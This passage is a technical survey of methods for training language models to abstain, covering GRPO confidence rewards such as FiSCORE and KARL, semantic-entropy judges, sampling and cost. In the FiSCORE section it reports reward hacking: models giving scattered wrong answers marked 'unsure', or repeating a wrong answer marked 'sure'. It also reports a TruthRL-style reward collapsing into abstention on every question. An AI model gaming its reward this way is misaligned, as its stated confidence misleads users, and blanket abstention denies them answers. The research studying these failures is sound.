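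Most of the recent methods use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ replies to one question, and each reply $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting how much the model can change. The agreement score can use the same group of ten replies, so the only extra computation is clustering them.

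*UAlign* (2024) was an earlier attempt to get from agreement to a reward. It passed a confidence score and the semantic entropy to a classifier, along with the question and the answer, and used the classifier's verdict as the reward in an older algorithm called PPO. An and Xu dropped the classifier. Their method, FiSCORE, has the model write an answer and then the word "sure" or "unsure", and treats "unsure" as an abstention. An entailment model clusters the ten answers. If answer $i$ falls in a cluster of size $|C_i|$, its confidence reward is

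$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |C_i| \ge 5 \text{ and the model wrote "sure"} \\ 1 & \text{if } |C_i| < 5 \text{ and the model wrote "unsure"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model also gets a reward for following the output format, with a weight of 2, and one for matching the gold answer, with a weight of 4. Suppose its ten replies to the juice question split 7–2–1 during training and express the mixture of confidence in this table.

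| Reply | Number | Confidence | Format | Gold answer | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute Maid, sure | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | +0.79 |
| Minute Maid, unsure | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | +0.26 |
| Fanta or Simply, unsure | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1.31 |
| Fanta, sure | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.83 |

The gold answer has the main effect here, pushing the model towards Minute Maid. The confidence reward adjusts how much confidence the model should assign to each answer.

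Without the gold-answer column, "Fanta, unsure" would get the same reward as "Minute Maid, sure". When An and Xu set the weight of the gold-answer reward to zero, the model ended up abstaining on almost everything, because it could get the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and calling them "unsure". They had added the gold-answer reward to prevent the opposite trick, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time and calls it "sure". In both cases, the model raises its reward by changing its answers to match its stated confidence.

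Rewarding agreement lets the model influence the samples whose agreement is measured, and FiSCORE needs a gold answer for every training question to limit this. Semantic-entropy tuning avoids the problem because its labels come from samples drawn before training starts.

### One label per question or one reward per answer

An and Xu's main argument for FiSCORE is that a single label treats all answers to a question alike. At a threshold of 0.75, semantic-entropy tuning teaches the model to decline the juice question, even though its most common answer, by a clear margin, is correct. FiSCORE can encourage "sure" after Minute Maid and "unsure" after Fanta. Because the model writes its confidence after its answer, it can judge that answer as well as the question's difficulty.

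To test whether this helps, An and Xu built a baseline called GRPO-SE, which uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm but with the per-question labels from semantic-entropy tuning. On the juice question, the GRPO-SE model answered correctly six times out of ten but labeled five of those correct answers "unsure". The FiSCORE model also answered correctly six times out of ten, and it labeled all six correct answers "sure" and all four wrong answers "unsure".

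That example was chosen, but the average results mostly agree with it. An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on how well they balanced answering questions the original model could answer with declining those it couldn't. FiSCORE beat GRPO-SE with both models on all three datasets not used in training, for example by 70.8 to 65.0 with Llama on TriviaQA. On ParaRel itself, the two methods scored nearly the same with Llama, and GRPO-SE scored higher with Qwen, 79.0 to 76.6.

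An and Xu credit the per-answer reward for the improvement, but FiSCORE also used gold answers in training, while GRPO-SE trained on data with the model's own answers as targets. Llama's accuracy on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4% with FiSCORE, which suggests that the model learned new answers as well as better judgement. A cleaner test would give both methods the same gold-answer reward.

FiSCORE's training data also leaves out every question with a semantic entropy below 1. An and Xu removed these questions because they would make the model abstain too rarely and give GRPO too little variation to work with. When seven of ten samples agree, the entropy is at most 0.94, so the filter discards every question on which seven or more samples agree, which would include the juice question. It would also discard the Sydney question, where the gold-answer reward might have corrected a consistent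 mistake.

### Rewards without gold answers, and with them

Other researchers have used agreement alone as a reward, usually to improve a model's answers rather than to teach it to abstain. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) describes two such methods. TTRL treats the majority answer as if it were correct, and EMPO trains the model to lower its semantic entropy. Both make the model more consistent, whether or not its answers are right.

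*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that GRPO makes this worse when the majority is weak. If a fraction $f$ of the replies match the majority answer and only those earn a reward, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. That is 0.5 when 80% of the replies agree, but 2 when only 20% do, so GRPO reinforces each majority reply most strongly when the majority is least trustworthy. The paper instead rewards the majority answer only when the replies are sharply concentrated on it. An abstention method would turn the remaining questions, where the replies are scattered, into "I don't know" examples.

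Much of the newer work on abstention rewards relies on gold answers or some other checkable signal. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six such methods from 2025 and 2026. One of them, TruthRL, gives a reply +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and an intermediate reward $r$ if it abstains. This contains a threshold of its own. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from answering, so it should answer only when

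$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

With $r=0$, the cut-off is 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the abstention reward controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

In practice, training may not stop at the cut-off. Gao and colleagues found that a TruthRL-style reward with $r=0$ could make a model abstain on every question. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores above the group average. The model abstains more and more before it learns which questions it can answer. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and learning stops.

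KARL avoids this by making the reward for abstaining depend on the group's replies. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one reply is correct, and +1 if none is. KARL also begins with a stage that rewards only correct answers on part of the data, so the model first learns to answer what it can. On a set of real Google queries, KARL cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% and raised its correct answers from 38.7% to 42.7%. *TIAR* (2026) also uses the whole group, but it adjusts the advantage of an abstention according to how often the attempted answers were correct.

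KARL's rule tolerates much more disagreement than any of the entropy thresholds. It would penalise abstaining on the juice question even if only one of ten samples had given the correct answer, Minute Maid, and the other nine had all been different. Semantic-entropy tuning would turn that question into an "I don't know" example at every threshold Tjandra and colleagues tried. KARL can encourage the one correct answer because the gold answer identifies it, whereas agreement gives no reason to prefer it to the other nine.

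## What if the judge of "same meaning" is wrong?

Semantic entropy is calculated from cluster sizes, which depend on a judge, usually an entailment model, that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. If the judge puts answers with the same meaning into different clusters (a false split), the entropy rises, which can turn a question the model can answer into an "I don't know" example. A false merge, which puts answers with different meanings into the same cluster, hides disagreement, so a guess can remain as a training target.

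### How one wrong verdict changes a label

If all ten samples give Paris as the capital of France but the judge wrongly puts one in a separate cluster, the entropy is 0.33 instead of 0. At a threshold of 0.25, the lowest that Tjandra and colleagues tried, this mistake changes the training target from "Paris" to "I don't know the answer."

Even a fairly accurate judge could often split answers that mean the same thing. The first sample starts a cluster, and the judge compares each of the other nine with it. If the judge misses one true match in 20, and its mistakes are independent, all nine join the cluster only 63% of the time ($0.95^9$). The other 37% of consistent questions would become "I don't know" examples. At a threshold of 0.50, the label changes only if at least two answers split off, which happens about 7% of the time. These error rates are more realistic for answers in full sentences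 than for a model that words its answer the same way every time, where they are too high because a judge is unlikely to split identical strings.

Suppose the model guesses a year ten times, giving 1912 four times, 1913 three times and 1914 three times. The entropy is 1.09. If the judge treats 1913 and 1914 as the same answer, the samples form clusters of six and four, and the entropy falls to 0.67. At a threshold of 0.75, the model would then train on whichever year it gave at low temperature.

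Low thresholds are most sensitive to false splits, and high thresholds to false merges. With a threshold of 2.25, one false merge among ten different answers changes the label, because it lowers the entropy from 2.30 to 2.16.

False splits occasionally help. If all ten of a model's answers name Sydney as the capital of Australia and the judge wrongly separates one from the rest, the question becomes an "I don't know" example, as it should. But false splits also happen to correct answers, so if a model's consistent answers are usually right, most of the questions lost this way will be ones the model knows.

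### Where the mistakes come from

The two-way entailment test is biased towards splitting answers into separate clusters. It puts two answers in the same cluster only if the judge finds that each entails the other, so one wrong verdict is enough to separate answers that mean the same thing, while it takes two wrong verdicts to merge answers that differ.

Answers are often split into different clusters because one is more detailed than the other. The prompt that Tjandra and colleagues gave to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of their two judges, includes a worked example about whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair. The first answer is a pie-man, and the second is a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. The prompt gives "neutral" as the right verdict on whether the first entails the second, so the two answers belong in different clusters. This verdict is logically correct, but it is right for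 an abstention label only if the extra animals matter.

Names, dates and numbers can cause the judge to separate answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that don't. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" refer to the same man, but a judge without that information may treat them as different answers. False merges are more likely when answers look almost alike, such as "1913" and "1914" or two sentences that differ only in a surname.

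The clustering algorithm can also introduce errors. It compares each answer with only one member of each cluster, on the assumption that two answers matching a third also match each other. A real judge's verdicts may not follow this rule. Suppose a model gives the length of a river as 300 km four times, 320 km twice and 340 km four times, and the judge accepts a difference of 20 km but not 40. If a 320 km answer comes first, all the others match it and the entropy is zero. If any other answer comes first, the answers split into clusters of six and four, and the entropy is 0.67. The label can therefore depend on the order of the samples. A labeller can check for this without drawing new samples by storing the judge's verdict on every pair and repeating the clustering in several random orders.

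*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) avoids pairwise comparisons. A language model judge reads the answers one at a time and either assigns each to an existing label or writes a new one. Order can still matter, because the judge could assign a later answer of "1924" to a vague early label such as "1920s". The prompt is meant to prevent this by requiring short, specific labels that always include the number when the answer is numeric.

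Refusals among the samples also cause splits. "I'm not sure" and "I don't have enough information to answer that" both decline to answer, but neither strictly entails the other. If all ten samples are refusals, a split does no harm. The target becomes "I don't know the answer" instead of the model's standard answer, which would be the target if the refusals formed one cluster with zero entropy and is probably a refusal too.

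A mixture of answers and refusals is more troublesome. If six samples say Paris and four refuse in different words, the entropy is 0.67 when the refusals share a cluster and 1.23 when each has its own. At a threshold of 1.00, splitting the refusals would turn a question the model usually answers into an "I don't know" example. Matta and colleagues label all refusals "Unknown" and leave them out of the agreement score. Someone labelling data for abstention may prefer to count them, since refusing four times in ten is a sign of some uncertainty.

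### How accurate are the clusters?

The most direct way to check a judge is to compare its clusters with ones made by a person. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues did this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), using 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". They drew 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and one annotator sorted them by meaning.

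The table gives their results for questions whose answers had more than one meaning. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the method and the annotator agree. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is based only on matches. It is the geometric mean of precision (the share of pairs grouped by the method that belong together) and recall (the share of pairs that belong together that the method groups).

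| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN with radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN with radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The last three methods use embeddings, which represent each answer as a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. DBSCAN joins answers that lie within a chosen radius of each other, and HDBSCAN is a related method that does not need a fixed radius. With the right radius, embeddings did about as well as entailment, but doubling that radius cut agreement from 0.82 to 0.66. Finding a good radius here required human-made clusters.

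The small DeBERTa model did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, even though McCabe and colleagues did not show it the question. They had asked for answers in complete sentences, which usually repeat enough of the question to make sense alone. But both judges disagreed with the annotator on about 15% of pairs.

A second check gave a much better result, with clustering accuracy estimated at 94%. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. A large DeBERTa model clustered the answers. Claude 4.5 then judged whether each cluster held a single meaning and whether different clusters had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its judgements by hand. Most of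 the errors were verbose refusals wrongly split into separate clusters.

Matta and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that clustering by a language-model judge is highly reliable. But the audit tested DeBERTa and used Claude only to check the result, so it is little evidence about their own judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also used a different procedure. The audit is also small. If the 94% is a share of questions, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 88% to 97%. Because the human reviewers started from Claude's verdicts, they may have missed some errors that an independent annotator would have caught.

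Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, report the worst results for entailment. They assembled 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differ greatly in length, such as a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence that repeats the question. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.27 for pairs made of a full sentence and the bare reference answer.

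These results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of answers. Lamb and colleagues showed the model ten worked examples before each question, which encourages short answers in a uniform style, while Hoche and colleagues chose pairs of answers that differ as much as possible in length. A judge's accuracy on one kind of answer therefore does not carry over to another, and a labeller can avoid many false splits by prompting the model for answers in one fixed format.

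Gold labels have this problem too, because someone or something has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the gold answer. Lamb and colleagues compared two checkers on TriviaQA, one based on word overlap and the other on two-way entailment. The two agreed on 91% of answers, so the gold label would depend on the choice of checker for about one question in eleven.

### Same meaning or same fact?

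Hoche and colleagues argue that entailment is the wrong test, because two answers should count as the same if they state the same fact in reply to the question, whatever else they say. They also point out that researchers have worked mostly on the formula that turns comparisons into a score, and have relied on models built for other purposes to make the comparisons.

Ordinary embeddings make the opposite mistake to entailment models by rating contradictory answers as similar. When Hoche and colleagues rewrote correct answers to change only the key fact, a general-purpose embedding model gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share a topic and most of their words. A method that merges such answers would hide the disagreement that abstention labels are based on.

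Their remedy is to train an embedding model for the task. It reads the question together with one answer and produces a vector of length 1. The training data consist of triplets: two correct answers to a question, with vectors $a$ and $p$, and an incorrect answer to the same question, with vector $n$. For each triplet, training minimises

$$\max(0,\; a\cdot n - a\cdot p + 0.2).$$

The loss is zero when the first correct answer is more similar to the second than to the incorrect one by at least 0.2. Because the incorrect answer addresses the same question and often has the same sentence structure, the model has to rely on the factual difference to tell them apart. It also processes each answer only once, whereas an entailment model has to process pairs of answers.

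Hoche and colleagues put the new comparison into several existing uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, and performance improved in 120 of 126 settings. The best combination averaged an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest baseline. This is good evidence that poor comparisons make these scores less accurate, though the experiments tested error detection and not abstention training.

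The method also reintroduces reference answers, which another language model used to mark sampled answers as correct or incorrect when building the triplets. These references come from a separate dataset and are needed only once, so labelling new questions still requires no answer key. Because every matching pair in training consists of two correct answers, the embedding model might learn partly to recognise correctness as well as agreement. Hoche and colleagues maintain that it groups answers that agree whether or not they are right. Either way, if a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times, the ten vectors are identical, so better comparisons cannot reveal the mistake.

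Factual equivalence has its own problem when answers contain more than was asked. If ten samples all name Paris but each adds a different founding date, comparing only the capitals gives zero entropy. The training target is then the model's standard answer, which includes an unreliable date.

### Clustering without entailment

In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) keep a general-purpose embedding model but choose the clusters more carefully. They embed each answer together with its question and group the vectors with K-Medoids, an algorithm that builds each cluster around one of the actual answers. To choose the number of clusters, they reject loose ones and stop when extra clusters bring little improvement. Their method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though often by a small margin. With Llama-2-7B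 on TriviaQA, for example, it scored 0.801, compared with 0.784 for ordinary semantic entropy, with reported uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.03.

A method with a good AUROC can still be unsuitable for labelling, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks questions, while a fixed threshold also depends on the score's level. As Raveendran and colleagues describe the algorithm, it puts all the answers in one cluster only when their vectors are practically identical. Otherwise it considers only groupings with at least two clusters. It would therefore always wrongly split ten differently worded answers of "Paris", giving a discrete entropy of at least 0.33, above the lowest threshold of Tjandra and colleagues. Their formula weights answers by probability, so the entropy may be lower, but the answers would still be split. Tuning the clustering rules also requires gold answers, because the researchers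 chose the settings that gave the highest AUROC for each model and dataset.

Another approach avoids all-or-nothing clusters. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* scores the similarity between pairs of answers, so a doubtful match changes the score a little instead of moving an answer from one cluster to another. EigV, which also did well in Ou and colleagues' comparison, uses the entailment model's probabilities instead of its final classifications. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how well they detected errors. EigV was in the leading group, the score from *Beyond Semantic Entropy* came sixth, and discrete semantic entropy was among the bottom five. Graded scores still need a threshold to become labels, but a single misjudged pair is less likely to move a question across that threshold.

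### What a better judge does for the trained model

Tjandra and colleagues directly tested how much the judge matters for abstention training. They used two judges, DeBERTa and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to make labels from the same samples, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set of labels. R-Tuning-U is a third case, because it uses string entropy, which is equivalent to a judge that treats any two differently worded answers as having different meanings. The table gives the average accuracy-engagement distance on held-out questions from the training datasets, where lower is better.

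| Judge used for the labels | One-sentence answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string match (R-Tuning-U) | 0.521 | 0.438 |
| DeBERTa | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.364 | 0.428 |
| None (model before training) | 0.380 | 0.467 |

For short answers, the choice of judge made little difference, and all three sets of labels improved the model. For one-sentence answers, whether training helped depended on the judge. Labels from Llama-3-70B-Instruct improved the model's score from 0.380 to 0.364 (lower is better), while DeBERTa's labels worsened it to 0.411. The pattern was the same on datasets the model had not trained on, where the one-sentence score was 0.425 before training, 0.406 with Llama's labels and 0.432 with DeBERTa's.

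Tjandra and colleagues picked the best of nine entropy thresholds for each judge. If DeBERTa had raised the entropy of every question by the same amount, a higher threshold would have corrected for it. DeBERTa's labels still did worse, which suggests that its errors varied from question to question. Exact string matching is the extreme case, because it gives the maximum entropy to any question whose ten answers are all worded differently.

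An earlier paper, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), seems to point the other way. It used agreement among answers to rank a model's own texts and trained on the resulting preference pairs. Plain word matching worked better than asking GPT-3.5 to decide which answers matched.

They suggest that word matching consistently underestimates semantic entropy, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions and so makes the rankings noisier. The first claim looks backwards, because strict matching treats different wordings of one answer as different answers, which should overestimate entropy. Only loose matching, such as merging any two answers that share a word, would underestimate it.

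The point about consistency still holds after the correction, because a preference pair depends only on which of two texts scores higher. A judge that raises or lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change the pairs. But word matching is unlikely to be that regular, since it penalises answers that can be phrased in many ways more than it penalises dates. A simpler explanation is that each question in this experiment asked for one fact, often a name or date with few alternative wordings. Word matching would then rarely separate answers that mean the same thing, just as exact matching did little harm to short answers in the experiment by Tjandra and colleagues, while GPT-3.5 could still add mistakes.

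## How many samples are needed, at what temperature and cost?

Even with a perfect judge of meaning, ten samples give only an estimate of how a model's answers are distributed, and another ten might produce a different label. More samples reduce this error but take more compute. Temperature also changes the distribution that the samples estimate.

### What few samples do to a label

If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, five samples will all give that answer with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and ten will with probability $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. If it gives that answer 70% of the time, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.03. So with five samples, a model that gives other answers 30% of the time will still look fully consistent about one time in six.

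The table covers one question, to which the model gives one answer 90% of the time and a single alternative the other 10%. The true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. This is below a threshold of 0.50, so the training target should be the model's answer.

| Samples | Chance that all agree | Chance of an "I don't know" label at 0.50 | Average measured entropy | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
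| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

With ten samples, two dissenting answers are enough to cross the threshold, and this happens about a quarter of the time. Using twenty samples halves that error. But more samples don't help if the rule requires all answers to agree, because unanimity gets rarer as the number of samples grows, so the rule becomes stricter.

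The average measured entropy is below 0.33 in every row. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, review this bias, which statisticians worked out in the 1950s, before turning to image generators. Entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Sampled frequencies average out to the true probabilities, so their entropies must average out to the true entropy or less. For $r$ possible meanings and a large number of samples $n$, the shortfall is roughly

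$$\frac{r-1}{2n}.$$

With ten samples, the formula gives 0.05 nats for two meanings, close to the 0.06 in the table, and 0.20 for five. It fails when there are more meanings than samples, where the cap of $\ln n$ on the measured entropy matters more.

For labelling, the bias is often a smaller problem than the noise. In the example, ten-sample estimates have a standard deviation of 0.21 nats, more than three times the bias. The bias is largest on questions whose answers can have many different meanings, and most of those questions are far enough above the threshold to get the right label anyway.

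### Correcting for meanings the samples missed

McCabe and colleagues correct the entropy by estimating how many meanings the samples missed. In their simple model, if the answers to a question have five possible meanings, with frequencies in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, ten samples miss one of them on average.

The correction comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. If $f_1$ of the $n$ samples are in clusters of their own, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$. Dividing the number of observed clusters by $\hat C$ estimates the total number of meanings. When all the samples differ, $\hat C$ is zero and this estimate is undefined. McCabe and colleagues therefore also estimate the number of meanings with EigV, the graded agreement score. They use the larger of the two estimates, or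 EigV alone when all the samples differ.

They then set $\hat C$ to the number of observed clusters $k$ divided by this estimated total, and compute

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of samples in cluster $i$. Multiplying by $\hat C$ reserves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance of seeing a meaning at least once in $n$ samples, so dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings.

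The fruit juice question, with its 7–2–1 split, has one answer that appears only once, so its estimated Good–Turing coverage is 0.9. Correcting the entropy with this estimate raises it from 0.80 to 1.004 nats. At a threshold of 1.00, this would turn the question into an "I don't know" example, although the model's most frequent answer is correct. Corrected scores therefore need their own threshold.

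McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on four question sets, using five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true value is unknown, so they measured error against the likelihood-weighted entropy of 100 samples. The corrected ten-sample estimate had a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected one in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

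The remaining error is large. A mean squared error of 0.45 corresponds to a typical error of 0.67 nats, nearly three steps on the grid of thresholds that Tjandra and colleagues tried. Much of it may come from questions that draw answers with many different meanings, where even a large error doesn't change the label, but the averages combine these questions with borderline ones.

The correction can also magnify a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly separates one of ten matching answers from the rest, the correction counts it as evidence of more unseen meanings and can raise the entropy from 0.33 to 0.53, past a threshold of 0.50. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that false splits can make the final estimate too high. When all ten samples agree, Good–Turing has no lone answers to count, so the entropy stays at zero even if more samples would have shown disagreement.

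### Stopping when the answer is clear enough

Drawing a fixed number of samples uses as much compute on an obvious question as on a doubtful one. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) vary the number. Their method keeps a range of plausible distributions over meanings, updates it after each sample, and calculates the mean and variance of the entropy across that range. It stops sampling once the variance falls below a chosen limit.

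The method also uses the probability that the model gave to each sampled answer. A meaning is at least as probable as all the distinct wordings of it sampled so far combined. If the first sample is "Paris" and the model gave that exact string a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05. With five possible meanings, the entropy cannot exceed 0.27 nats, so one sample is enough to determine the label at any threshold above that. The bound is much less useful for full sentences, because each exact wording has a low probability even when the model gives one meaning nearly all the probability.

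Ciosek and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Mistral Small 24B, using four datasets, which cover trivia, search queries, reading-comprehension questions and simple arithmetic. With the adaptive rule, the method needed 41% fewer generations than earlier estimators of semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. The next table shows the average AUROC across the 12 combinations of model and dataset when every question gets the same number of samples.

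| Samples per question | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Counting clusters is useless with one sample because the entropy is always zero. With five samples, it works nearly as well as the Bayesian method, so the Bayesian method helps mainly when there are very few samples and in deciding when to stop sampling.

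For a labelling job, the saving may be smaller than 41%. The method starts from an estimate of how many different meanings the answers to a question usually have. Ciosek and colleagues based theirs on 100 answers to each of 200 questions per dataset, or 20,000 generations. At ten samples per question, a 41% saving would make up for those generations only after about 4,900 questions, although a smaller preliminary sample might work nearly as well. The method also needs token probabilities, which some model interfaces don't provide.

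Labelling allows a simpler form of early stopping, because the label depends only on which side of the threshold a question's entropy falls. With a budget of ten samples and a threshold of 0.50, three different answers in the first three samples already fix the label. Even if the other seven all matched one of those answers, the 8–1–1 split would have an entropy of 0.64. Stopping there saves seven generations. The rule saves at most one generation on consistent questions, because nine samples must agree before the tenth can no longer change the label.

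### Choosing a temperature

If the temperature is too low, the samples agree more often than the model's own probabilities imply, and if it is too high, they agree less often. This effect is easy to calculate when a single token decides between two answers. The table gives the chance that ten samples all produce the more likely answer.

| Favourite's probability at temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
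|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

At temperature 0.2, a model that is almost evenly divided between two answers gives the same answer ten times in a row 29% of the time. In those cases, a labeller would see no sign that the model was divided.

High temperatures do more damage than the table suggests, because a real vocabulary contains thousands of unlikely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the right token has probability 0.9 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. At temperature 1.5, the right token's probability falls to 0.30. Most samples then begin with a token that had probability 0.0001 at temperature 1. Many of these samples will end up in clusters of their own, so the question would become an "I don't know" example because of the sampling settings.

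Temperature 1 is a sensible default because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and the theoretical reasons to expect calibration apply to those probabilities. Those reasons are weaker for models trained to follow instructions, which are often overconfident. A slightly higher temperature might compensate, but finding the right one would take some gold answers. Researchers have mostly kept the two temperatures that Farquhar and colleagues used. Ciosek and colleagues did too, explaining that they tuned neither because generating answers is expensive.

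Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) compare sampling temperatures directly in *HACK*. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts with one prompt but got wrong with another, equally innocent prompt. They measured semantic entropy from ten samples on the prompt that led to the wrong answer. For two Mistral models, more of these errors had low entropy at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1. An agreement label would mark such low-entropy questions "answer", so the lower temperature would let more errors into the training targets if the threshold stayed the same. But lower temperatures also make correct answers more consistent, so the comparison does not show which temperature better separates right answers from wrong ones once the threshold is adjusted.

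Labels based on gold answers seem to depend much less on these settings. Simhi and colleagues sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions by whether a model's answers were always, sometimes or never correct. They repeated this under eight configurations, which varied the temperature (0.5, 1 or 1.5), the number of samples (five or ten), the maximum answer length or the prompt. On average, two configurations put 92% to 94% of the questions in the same class. Removing the worked examples from the prompt lowered this the most, to about 80%.

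Agreement labels do not have that stability. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital ten times at low temperature might name Sydney, Melbourne and Perth at a higher one. Its answers are wrong at both temperatures, so the gold-based class stays the same, but the entropy rises from zero and the agreement label may change.

These experiments on sample counts and temperature measure how accurate a score is, how well it detects errors, or how stable a classification is. None of them trains a model to abstain, and a trained model may respond differently to the same settings. Fine-tuning combines thousands of labels, so random labeling mistakes can partly cancel out. A temperature that is too low biases many labels in the same direction, and adding more questions will not remove that bias. A direct test would label the same questions with five, ten and twenty samples at several temperatures,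 train one model on each set of labels, and compare the models' coverage and accuracy.

### What the labels cost

Labelling 2,000 questions with ten samples each takes 20,000 generations, plus 2,000 for the standard answers. Tjandra and colleagues labelled four sets of that size, which took 88,000 generations in total.

Clustering the samples takes 9 comparisons per question if all ten agree and 45 if all ten differ. Judging each comparison in both directions doubles this to between 18 and 90 judgements per question, or 36,000 to 180,000 in total. A labeller can reduce this by skipping the judge for identical strings and skipping the second direction whenever the first fails. Taking five samples instead of ten halves the generations and cuts the maximum number of comparisons per question from 45 to 10.

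The choice of judge can affect the total computation more than the number of samples does. If an answer is 20 tokens long and a judge's prompt is 200, the model being labelled generates 400,000 tokens across the 20,000 samples, while a language-model judge reads between 7 and 36 million. Each token also takes about nine times as much computation for the judge if it is Llama-3-70B-Instruct and the other model has 8 billion parameters. A small DeBERTa model avoids most of this computation, but its labels made the trained model worse when the answers were full sentences.

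The whole job is inexpensive if the judge is small. Simhi and colleagues report that all their experiments, including more than 800,000 answers of up to five tokens from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, took two to four weeks on one GPU. Even if generating those answers took all of that time, 20,000 of them would take only 8 to 16 hours and cost at most $32, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Full sentences would cost several times more.

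Whether agreement labels are cheaper than gold labels depends on where the gold answers come from. TriviaQA already includes them, so a gold label needs one generation and one comparison with the reference. Agreement labels need about ten times as many generations, so lower cost is not a reason to use them there.

When experts have to write the answers, labelling instead costs more than sampling. If an expert takes five minutes per question and charges $60 an hour, 2,000 answers take 167 hours and cost $10,000. If each question needs half an hour of research, they would cost $60,000. Even the 500 gold answers that Tjandra and colleagues' method needs for choosing a threshold would cost $2,500 at the five-minute rate, far more than the sampling. These are all one-time costs, whereas checking agreement when users ask questions adds a sampling cost for every question.

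### More questions or more samples?

A budget of 20,000 generations could cover 2,000 questions with ten samples each, 4,000 with five, or 1,000 with twenty. Training should usually benefit more from the extra questions. A model learns to abstain on kinds of question, such as the birthplaces of obscure people, and what it learns depends on the labels across the whole group. If a labeller estimates the average agreement in such a group from $N$ questions with $n$ samples each, the variance of the estimate is

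$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nn},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much questions in the group differ from one another and $\sigma_w^2$ how much samples vary within a question. A fixed budget fixes $Nn$, and with it the second term. The first term shrinks as the number of questions grows, so spreading the samples over more questions gives a better estimate.

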